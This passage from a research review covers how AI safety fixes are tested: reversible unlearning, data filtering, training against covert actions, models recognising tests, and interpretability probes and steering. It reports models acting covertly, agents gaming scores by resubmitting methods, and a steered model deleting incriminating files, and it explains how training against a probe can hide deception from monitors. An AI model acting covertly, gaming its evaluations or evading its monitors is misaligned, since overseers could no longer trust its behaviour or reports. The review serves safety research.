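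*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Before unlearning, the model answered 64.3% of the questions correctly. Afterwards it scored about 30% with each method, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points.

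The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 200 steps of eight examples each, and nearly all of the lost performance returned. With the two older methods, training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore it. Those 1,600 examples could hardly have taught the model so much specialised virology, so the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights. The researchers' own method, K-FADE, resisted the Wikipedia text better but failed when the fine-tuning used related biology papers. This failure is weaker evidence that the knowledge had survived, because a model can also learn it afresh from such papers.

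Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless data that does not contain it. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning, reports an attack that recovered 54% of supposedly forgotten knowledge without access to the weights. It concludes that one common family of methods suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it.

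Newer methods have made some progress. In August 2026, *BLADE* reported a score of 0.97 out of 1 for making a model forget facts about invented authors while keeping its other abilities, compared with 0.83 for the next best of eight methods. But the method still did worse after a single round of fine-tuning on the forgotten material.

The most encouraging result comes from *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026), which changed how several existing unlearning methods update the weights, then fine-tuned the resulting models on a tenth of the forgotten material. These models recovered less of the material than models made with the standard methods, and the best stayed close to a model that had never seen it. But an attacker with more of the material could train for longer, so the result shows resistance only to a brief attack.

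Unlearning is more useful if the developer keeps control of the weights. McKinney and colleagues found that a developer can save the unlearning update and reapply it after a customer has fine-tuned the model, which restores some of the effect. A thief has no reason to reapply the update, so the tested methods offer little more protection than refusals if the weights are stolen.

### Leaving the material out

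In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on the same amount of text, and filtered the text for some of them.

The filter searched each document for technical terms taken from about 24,000 papers on topics related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review, and the filter flagged the rest. The stronger version discarded every flagged document. In the weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation.

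The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions related to biological threats. The researchers used only part of WMDP-Bio because models can guess some answers without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. Such shortcuts also make the unlearning results harder to interpret. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology might still use them, so a score of 30% may mean that unlearning disrupted the model's handling of the subject. McKinney and colleagues saw their models produce gibberish on some related topics, and they consider a score near chance a poor measure of unlearning.

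O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the papers themselves for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant. On the same kind of model, the best defences added after training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. The table lists these results beside those for unlearning, though the two studies used different models and different selections of questions.

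| | Unlearning after training | Filtering before training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on related biology papers | Nearly all performance back after 200 steps | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Restores performance with two of three methods | No effect |
| Latest time to apply the fix | Any time after training | Before the model sees the material |

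Filtering is therefore the better protection if someone steals the model, because it makes the weights themselves less dangerous. But it has to happen before training. If the developer waits until a test finds a dangerous ability, the model has already been trained on the material, and filtering would mean repeating the most expensive part of training.

The experiment also had an advantage a developer may not have. The researchers took the list of technical terms from the same papers they later used for the attack, and the test questions belong to the same project. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep out a subject already identified as dangerous, but not that it can keep out one nobody thought of. The models were also weak, because the researchers stopped training once an unfiltered model could answer half of the original test, and did not train any of them as a chatbot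 or agent.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions. An agent that can search the web could find some of the information it lacks and use it in the same way. A second defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented models from using the supplied passage. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

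Training for 10,000 steps is not a great obstacle either. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run it could presumably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part may be finding good material to train on. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

Filtering training data seems to work much less well on tendencies than on facts. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A model does not need any particular fact to be willing to deceive or exceed its instructions, so a developer has to change its conduct in another way.

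### Covert actions and the recognition of tests

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they had trained o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to consider written rules against covert actions before it acted. Covert actions include secretly breaking a restriction. In test situations unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

However, the model sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement, and did not establish how large that part was.

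Test awareness alone could explain the fall from 13% to 0.4% only if the model recognised a test in 97% of the situations where it used to act covertly. This assumes that the model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that training changes only how often it recognises one. 97% seems high for a side effect, so the training probably changed some of the model's conduct as well. But the model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so awareness could still explain the whole fall.

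In a separate run from the same research, OpenAI trained o3 for greater capability without the training against covert actions. During that run, the share of cases in which o3 showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This rise does not measure the effect of the safety training, but it suggests that a model can become better at recognising tests while its developer is trying to improve something else. A result from an early checkpoint may therefore not apply to the finished model.

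Both measurements rely on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI keeps from its automated graders because penalising it can teach concealment.

### From written dilemmas to agents

Other researchers have since tried to train conduct that carries over to new situations. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, create its own safety training. They wrote a short list of risks and a document describing good conduct. The model used these to generate about 14,000 dilemmas, with criteria for judging the answers.

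The dilemmas come in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action. Refusing both would be as wrong as agreeing to both, so the model can't succeed just by becoming more cautious. For each dilemma, the model writes 16 answers with access to the document. The best answer becomes a training example with the document removed, so the model learns to apply the principles without being shown them.

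All the training consisted of single questions and answers, but most safety tests placed the model in a different setting, for example as an agent with access to email or other tools.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment | Unethical actions by an email agent facing replacement | 79.1 | 3.8 |
| InstrumentalEval | Pursuit of goals such as power or avoiding shutdown | 56.6 | 19.7 |
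| AgentHarm | How far the agent carries out harmful requests | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| SycophancyEval | Correct answers after a user objects (higher is better) | 84.2 | 86.3 |

The model completed harmless agent tasks as well as before and refused slightly fewer innocent requests. Its score on a difficult science test fell by about three points.

The improvements on these tests, which differ in form from the training, are large but uneven. The first measure fell by 95%, while AgentHarm fell by only 35%. Agentic Misalignment covers only blackmail, leaking information and murder. It also dates from 2025, so the training data of a model built in 2026 may include descriptions of it. A score of 3.8 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks of how a model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

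Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of deliberative alignment, the general method that Apollo and OpenAI had used on o3. It reduced Agentic Misalignment from 79.1 to 11.6. This is some independent evidence that teaching a model to reason about rules works beyond the training examples, but it does not show how much of o3's improvement came from recognising tests.

The choice of reward also mattered when the researchers used reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the model only for following the general document, it became more willing to carry out harmful requests on AgentHarm than it was before the training (26.7, up from 22.6). When they rewarded it only for meeting the criteria for each dilemma, its results improved on AgentHarm but not on Agentic Misalignment. Combining the two rewards improved both.

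There is also evidence that such improvements often fail to carry over to other tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that better training methods may not solve the problem, because doing a task safely can be inherently more complicated than doing it at all. For example, deleting a file works the same way in every folder, but whether an agent may delete it depends on who owns the file and what they have agreed to. An agent that learned to clean up one company's files safely could therefore clean up another's just as efficiently but delete something important.

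These results are compatible with the improvements in Qwen. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on many different dilemmas about authority and harm, and the tests contained related questions in a new form. Success on those tests does not guarantee success on a task with dangers that the dilemmas did not cover.

### Ten failures and a hidden test

The best evidence that training on tests can produce more than shallow fixes comes from a study Anthropic cites to support dividing its benchmarks into separate sets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and obeying jailbreaks.

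For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. If any process produces shallow fixes, this one should have, because the agents repeatedly trained models until the score improved.

The researchers took several precautions against this. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks that determined their score but never saw the test questions. The operating system prevented them from opening the data for an additional held-out benchmark. A monitor checked each method's code before training and rejected any method that used test data or answers from a stronger model. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

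The scoring rule discouraged narrow fixes. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap the method closed between the original model's score and a perfect one. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which gives zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For example, one method closed 70.9% of the gap on one prompt-injection benchmark and 2.0% on another, but made results on a third benchmark worse by 11.9%. It therefore scores zero, although an ordinary average would give it about 20%.

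For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods. When they applied the chosen methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size, the improvement remained. They also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents new situations and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns. The trained models did better on almost every failure and length of conversation. Petri is a cleaner test than the benchmark because the researchers did not use it to choose the methods.

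Some held-out benchmarks were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the held-out benchmark moved from plain text to an agent with tools. For power seeking, it used new games from the same benchmark used to score the agents. For privacy, it used another regulation in a benchmark the agents had already worked on. The power-seeking and privacy tests were closer to new examples of the same task.

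The study also gives a reason to use more than one benchmark during training. The method that closed 70.9% of the gap on one benchmark came from agents scored only on that benchmark. The researchers repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not worked on was close to zero. This is close to what the LessWrong commenter feared.

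### How far a better score can be trusted

Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods with better benchmark scores did better in the Petri audits. For two of the failures, they ranked the methods and audited one from the bottom, one from near the bottom, one from the middle and one from the top. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Rank by benchmark score | Deception | Prompt injection |
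|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and middle methods. After that, the agents kept raising their benchmark scores, but the audit results improved little or not at all. On deception, the difference between the middle and top methods is within the margin of error. This is roughly what Goodhart's law predicts, but four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish where the benefit stops.

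The lowest-ranked method for reducing deception slightly improved the model's benchmark scores, but in the audit the model was significantly more deceptive than before the training. Training on tests can therefore make a model worse even as its test scores improve. A careful developer would not choose this method, because it was the weakest of the successful ones, but a developer who stopped at the first sign of improvement might.

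Even the best methods reduced the failures without removing them. A deception score of 5.7 is far from safe, and the best method for sycophancy closed only 26.4% of the gap on its benchmarks. The models also became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for five of the failures. The ability check did not flag these losses because its tests were too small to distinguish them reliably from chance.

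The researchers also found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the cheating attempts reached the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and the researchers reported none of them as a final result. They warn that agents trying harder to avoid detection might do more damage.

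### Larger models and the limits of the evidence

Chen and colleagues also had agents work for a week on each of two larger open-weight models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, to reduce ten failures at once. The average audit score improved from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. However, the agents were trying to improve the Petri audit score itself in these runs, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

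This made evaluation awareness more of a concern, so the researchers added a check for it. A judge rated each conversation from 1, for no sign that the model recognised the test, to 10, for a model that said unprompted that it was being tested and explained how it knew. The researchers excluded any method that raised the rating measurably above the untrained model's. Both untrained models scored almost exactly 1, so the improvement did not come from models openly recognising the audit. The check could not detect a model that recognised the audit without saying so. To detect that, researchers need to examine the model's internals, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

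Another check caught far more methods, because 69 of the 73 rejected in the run on the 32-billion-parameter model had made it refuse too many harmless requests. These included the highest-scoring method of all, which scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best method that passed. Without this check, the agents would have found a model that seemed much safer but was mainly less willing to help.

The study's most relevant experiment for frontier developers used Claude Sonnet 5 as an agent to train a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, produced an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. These scores cover only the ten failures in question and again come from the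 audit that the agent was trying to improve on. Still, the result suggests that fairly simple training on a small dataset can achieve much of the needed improvement on problems a developer knows how to measure.

The experiments are less informative about problems that have no benchmark, because the agents need a score to improve, and some dangerous behaviour may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. The main experiments used half an hour of training and short evaluations, while some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer that applies such a fix before that training would have to test for the failure again afterwards, in situations not used in the fix or the first round of tests.

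## Mechanistic understanding as a standard for mitigation

The LessWrong commenter who objected to training against tests also described a plan they would have welcomed. When a test raised a warning, the developer would stop until it understood "every mechanistic detail" of the bad behaviour. It would then remove the behaviour by several methods. The developer would have to understand how each method works inside the model, and expect each to hold far beyond that test and to be enough by itself.

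Suppose an agent sometimes deletes log files that record its own mistakes. A behavioural test counts the deletions in staged situations. A mechanistic account would identify the internal computations that mark a file as incriminating and those that then cause the deletion. The developer could then predict that the agent would also alter database entries that record its mistakes, even if no test covers databases, and choose a fix that addresses both behaviours.

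Using several methods guards against a mistake in any one of them, but much less against a mistake in the explanation they all rely on. Suppose the developer's explanation of the behaviour has an 80% chance of being correct, and each method works 95% of the time if it is correct and never if it is wrong. One method then succeeds 76% of the time. With three independent methods, at least one succeeds just under 80% of the time, and adding more can't raise the figure above 80%. The standard therefore depends mostly on the quality of the explanation, and someone has to judge when an explanation is good enough.

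### Testing what the developer understands

Evan Hubinger, later the lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, proposed a related standard in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023), nine months before OpenAI published the Beta. He worried about models that try to deceive their testers. Detecting deception requires outwitting a capable model, which a developer may avoid by preventing deception from arising. If models were considered safe once they passed behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to work on prevention. He therefore wanted evaluators to examine whether the developer understands what kind of model it has and why training produced it. The requirements would become stricter as models became more capable.

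Hubinger explicitly did not ask for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability. A developer could also justify its claims by explaining how it trained the model, so in this respect he asked for less than the commenter did. But his standard also applies to a model that has passed every test, while the commenter's plan begins only after a test has found something wrong.

He thought behavioural tests were good enough for measuring abilities. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a task and the model hides its skill, it gets a poor score, and training pushes it to use the skill. A model that pretends to be aligned already gets a good score, so training does not correct the pretence. In a follow-up that July, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he wrote that evaluating alignment would probably require looking at mechanisms. By this reasoning, testers can measure what the hypothetical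 biology model knows without looking inside it, but behavioural tests may not be enough to establish that an agent will leave its logs alone.

The main obstacle is that nobody knows how a developer would prove that it understands a model. Hubinger and his commenters considered several possibilities.

| Proposed proof | What the developer would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Replace the internal activity that its explanation treats as irrelevant, and check that the behaviour stays the same | An explanation that calls the whole model relevant always passes |
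| Auditing games | Find hidden differences between models that someone has prepared | Tests the tools, not the understanding of one particular model |
| Prediction | Forecast how the model will behave on new tasks | The developer could train a similar model and watch what it does |
| Fixing by removal | Correct a failure by taking out training data and adding none | Retraining a frontier model is too expensive |
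| Explaining past failures | Show exactly why each earlier failure happened | Too late if a failure is irreversible |

Researchers can reduce some of these weaknesses. One commenter reported that Redwood Research was experimenting with a version of causal scrubbing that penalises large explanations and lets an adversary search for important parts the explanation left out. The problem with prediction is harder to solve, because a developer can't test the cases that matter most. A deceptive model might wait for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large to factor.

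Explaining past failures is probably the easiest of these to turn into a rule. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of deceptive behaviour and planned to investigate the cause. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not release a successor until it had found the cause and shown its evidence to someone outside the team.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

*The Story So Far*, an introduction on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes language models as "grown, not built". Developers choose the training process but don't write the computations that result from it. They can still read and change every number the model computes. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept such as "this is fiction" usually corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers, called a direction, and many such patterns share the same numbers.

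A probe checks activations for one chosen property. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect texts in which the model deceives and others in which it is honest, and record the activations for both. They then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for deception and low for honesty. For example, if there were only three activations, 3, 1 and 5, with weights 2, −1 and 0, the weighted sum would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 5. Real probes use thousands of activations but work the same way.

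A probe can show that a model holds information, but not that the model uses it. If an agent stops deleting logs after training but a probe still finds the pattern that used to precede a deletion, the training may have changed only the last step before the deletion. A low reading is harder to interpret, because the pattern may be gone or the model may now represent the same thing in a way the probe can't detect.

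A sparse autoencoder can find things researchers did not expect, whereas a probe detects only what they chose in advance. The autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that converts each list of the model's activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero. It is trained to use few features and still rebuild the original list accurately from them. Researchers, or another model, then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Researchers can compare features before and after a fix to see what else it changed. But the names are interpretations, and the rebuilt list never matches the original exactly, so some of the model's activity stays unexplained.

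Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations, or subtract one, while the model is running. Subtraction gives *h* − *αv*, where *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. Researchers can find a direction by running the model on two contrasting sentences and subtracting one set of activations from the other. If subtracting a particular direction makes the agent start deleting logs again, the fix depended on whatever that direction represents. Researchers also have to try random directions at the same strength, because any large disturbance might make a model behave badly.

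### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic used all three tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first such investigation of a frontier language model, to Anthropic's knowledge. As training progressed, the model remarked more often that it was being tested. The researchers wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without saying so, and whether recognising them made it behave better.

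The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most. For the main test, they measured these features only while the model was reading the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

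They then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and four came from pairs of sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, staged situations that give the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

| Test | Unsteered model mentions being tested | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour with test recognition suppressed |
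|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The rise from 0% to 8%, often used to summarise the result, is the effect of the most effective directions on one test. On the honeypots, most of the 14 directions produced misbehaviour rates between 1% and 5% or had no effect. Ten random features of the same strength as the autoencoder features produced no misbehaviour, which suggests the increase did not come from simply disturbing the model.

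The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots. The researchers concluded that recognition of tests explained some, but not all, of the newer model's improvement. The honeypots alone only weakly support this, because eight or nine failures in 100 are too close to 11 to establish which model is better. The sabotage test is stronger evidence, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases, compared with a few percent for the newer model even with recognition suppressed.

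Suppression had its largest effect on the honeypots, which closely resembled situations that Anthropic had used in training. One would expect this if training had partly taught the model to behave well in situations that look like its training. Three tests are too few to establish this explanation, and the financial crimes test had less recognition to suppress.

Steering also has side effects. In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it deleted them without discussing whether it should. The unsteered model may have recognised the test without saying so, or the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. Steering may also leave some recognition in place, so the true effect could be larger than the one measured.

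The researchers therefore also checked whether the features mattered when nobody interfered with the model. From 1,000 responses by an earlier version, they examined those that did not mention a test. Four of the features were slightly better than chance at predicting which of these responses were misaligned, so they explain only a small part of the variation.

Outside reviewers interpreted the improvement differently. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, said it could not rule out that low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thought this awareness was not the main explanation, because the model had also improved in situations where it could not have known it was being tested.

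The system card does not support the starker account given by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) says that the tests had measured the model's recognition of tests instead of its alignment, and that the model had deliberately chosen the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspected that recognising a test merely reminded it of its ethical principles. When the model misbehaved with recognition suppressed, it most often went along with harmful instructions or with a scenario that led it towards misconduct, rather than pursuing misaligned goals of its own.

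Even so, a developer that relied on the 0% score would have overestimated how well the model behaves in real use. The experiment showed this even though the researchers did not know how recognition affected the model's behavior. It gave the developer a better way to test a repair, though it repaired nothing itself and fell far short of the complete understanding the commenter demanded.

### Hidden goals and later system cards

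Researchers can't check an explanation of a real model's motives against a known answer, so one solution is to create a model whose motives they know. Nanda and colleagues describe a study in which Marks and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. This is an auditing game of the kind Hubinger discussed. The DeepMind team lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

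Success at this game may not carry over to commercial models. A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* noted that simple methods such as writing the start of the model's answer also seem very powerful in such studies, perhaps because the models haven't had intensive training to sound friendly. Companies put much more effort into how their products talk, so a commercial model's words might reveal less than a research model's, though the commercial model's internal activity might still reveal a lot.

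By 2026, Anthropic's reports on new models included analyses of their internals. *Section 4b*, by hugobowne, summarises a section on such analyses in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic has become better at detecting when models recognise tests, but it has not stopped newer models from doing so.

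### Why interpretability may never be reliable enough

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei argued that developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and that there are a huge number to try. He argued that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda (2025) now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide them for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He accepts that a model can fake good behaviour and that faking its internal computations seems harder, but he argues that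 people who point out the flaws of behavioural tests often overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability.

Current interpretability tools miss things, and researchers usually have no correct answer to compare their explanations with. Models also seem to contain many half-learned rules and special cases alongside the clean structures that researchers like to study. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that particular tools can't read them.

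Nanda's most important objection is that although finding a mechanism for deception is informative, finding none doesn't prove that it is absent, because researchers may have missed it. He asks whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%. In a model with 100 billion weights, understanding 99.9% would still leave 100 million unexplained.

A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round this by running only that part, which would leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. The discussion also raised the possibility that a harmful behaviour arises from many parts that each look sensible, in which case removing the unexplained part would not remove the behaviour.

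Nanda's objection applies less directly to the LessWrong commenter's plan, in which a test has already found the bad behaviour and researchers can study examples of it rather than search a whole model for a problem that may not exist. But after applying a fix, they have to show that the behaviour won't return in any situation, which again means proving an absence.

Taken literally, the commenter's standard would work as a ban. Hubinger could not name a model that anyone understood well enough to rule out dangerous failures, and Nanda does not expect current methods to provide that understanding. A developer bound by the rule would have to stop at the first serious warning and could not say when it would resume. People who would welcome that should argue for it as a restriction on development, because no available research programme would satisfy the condition.

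Nanda is cautious about his prediction, since advanced AI systems might do an enormous amount of interpretability research before anyone builds a superintelligence. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". Nanda still values partial understanding, and in the same interview he calls himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. He wants several imperfect checks that fail in different ways, like the probe and the text classifier that Anthropic combined.

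### Judging the tools by what they achieve

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from its earlier hope of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. The team now chooses a practical problem and measures progress with a "proxy task", an experiment on today's models that stands in for the real goal. To prepare for evaluating future models, for example, it might try to stop a current model from behaving differently in tests. It tries simple methods first and uses complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

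The change followed disappointing work on sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations and how few features they used. It learned more from applying them to tasks. The team had expected probes built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not, and results on unlearning were also poor. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

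They cite Claude Sonnet 4.5 as further evidence for simple methods, because the best direction came from a single pair of prompts and autoencoders did no better. This understates the autoencoder's value somewhat. In Anthropic's longer automated audits, at least two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and one of them was the autoencoder's feature for fake or suspicious content. Researchers had also found this feature by comparing versions of the model, which can't be done with a pair of prompts.

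A proxy task can mislead researchers in the same way a safety test can. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that plans its lies less openly. The team advises regularly looking for ways a proxy could differ from the real goal, and testing methods on different data.

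*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this is not enough. It says a field can't keep one scoreboard for understanding and another for practical results, because researchers will work on whatever raises the practical score, so the second scoreboard "eats the other". In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader doubted that great discoveries come from planning for practical results, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

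The DeepMind approach is useful to a developer deciding whether a fix is good enough because someone can check its claims. A researcher who claims to understand why a model deceives can predict which small change to a prompt will stop it, or the effect of suppressing a certain direction. For instance, researchers who thought that a single direction controlled refusals could predict that removing it would make a model comply with harmful requests. Correct predictions don't prove complete understanding, but a wrong one shows that the explanation needs work.

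### Training against an internal signal

A developer who trains a model until a probe no longer detects deception would probably make the probe useless as a check. Suppose a model has only two activations, and the probe reads the first. When the model is about to deceive, its activations are 4 and 0, so the probe reads 4. Training that penalises high readings could remove the deception, but it could also change the activations to 0 and 4 and train later layers to use the second activation instead of the first. The model would then deceive as before, but the probe would read 0.

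This can happen without the model planning to hide anything. Training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty, and moving information may take a smaller change than removing the behaviour. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, so the information could move to many other places. An internal signal may be more trustworthy than a model's words because companies have trained the words so heavily. Training on the signal could remove this advantage.

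The same problem could affect the steering experiment. If Anthropic trained a model until suppressing those 14 directions no longer caused misbehaviour, the model might have become better behaved, or it might have learned to recognise tests in some other way. Only a direction not used in the training could help distinguish the two.

A developer can still use internal evidence to find the cause of a problem. For example, if features for fictional content become active whenever a model behaves well, the developer could make its training situations more realistic, then check the result with a held-out probe. Like any held-out test, the probe would become less informative if the developer also used it to choose between versions. Keeping several probes helps only if they don't all depend on the same pattern.

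### Standards that a developer could meet now

A developer can combine held-out evaluations with partial internal evidence without claiming to understand the whole model. For the agent that deletes logs, the developer could proceed as follows.

1. Before changing the model, staff write down what they think causes the deletions and predict how the agent will behave in several new situations.
2. They check the predictions, revise the explanation if necessary, and train the model without using the held-out tests or the internal measurements.
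3. They run the held-out tests normally, and then again with the recognition of tests suppressed and with random directions for comparison.
4. They compare internal features before and after the fix, and look for changes that the explanation did not predict.
5. They report the original failure, the predictions and all the results, including the directions that had no effect.

The internal evidence is more useful the more dangerous models it catches that the held-out tests missed. Suppose a model that passed its held-out tests still has a 27% chance of being dangerous. If an internal check catches 30% of the remaining dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, passing it lowers the chance of danger to about 21%. A check that caught 80%, with the same rate of false flags, would lower it to about 7%. A check that caught only models the held-out tests had already rejected would add nothing.

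Nobody has good figures for how many dangerous models such checks catch, so a developer should not treat a clean result as the last piece of evidence it needs. A worrying result may be more useful, because it gives the developer a reason to delay a release that the behavioural tests would have allowed. Outsiders may still want to see the model misbehave. A commenter on Nanda's essay doubted that internal evidence alone would convince others that a model was deceptive. Steering can help by turning an internal finding into behaviour that others can observe.

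Developers could also have to provide more evidence for more capable models, as Hubinger proposed. A model rated below High might need only held-out tests. At High, the developer could also have to repeat those tests while suppressing the model's ability to recognize them, and at Critical, the developer might have to explain every serious failure so far before continuing. This rule would be much weaker than the commenter's demand, but if a developer failed it, an auditor could verify the specific reasons.

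### Forecasting dangerous abilities

A developer can also try to avoid creating a dangerous ability, rather than repair the model afterwards. SaferAI proposed forecasting such abilities for this purpose using what it calls "risk scaling laws", and preferred this to its other proposals. The developer measures a dangerous ability in a series of smaller models and extends the trend to the size of the planned model.

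With a forecast, the developer could identify in time which subjects to filter out of the training data. Forecasting does not require understanding the model's internal computations, but it can lead to a deeper change than most later fixes.

Suppose small models trained with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the computing power planned for the full model solve 1%, 3% and 8% of the tasks in a hacking test. Their odds of success roughly triple with each tenfold increase in computing power. If this continues, the full model will solve about 21% of the tasks. If the threshold is 20%, the developer should therefore prepare for a dangerous model. But if the odds only double in the last tenfold increase, the full model will solve about 15%, and if they quadruple, about 26%. The smallest model's result is also very uncertain, because 1% of a 100-task test is a single success.

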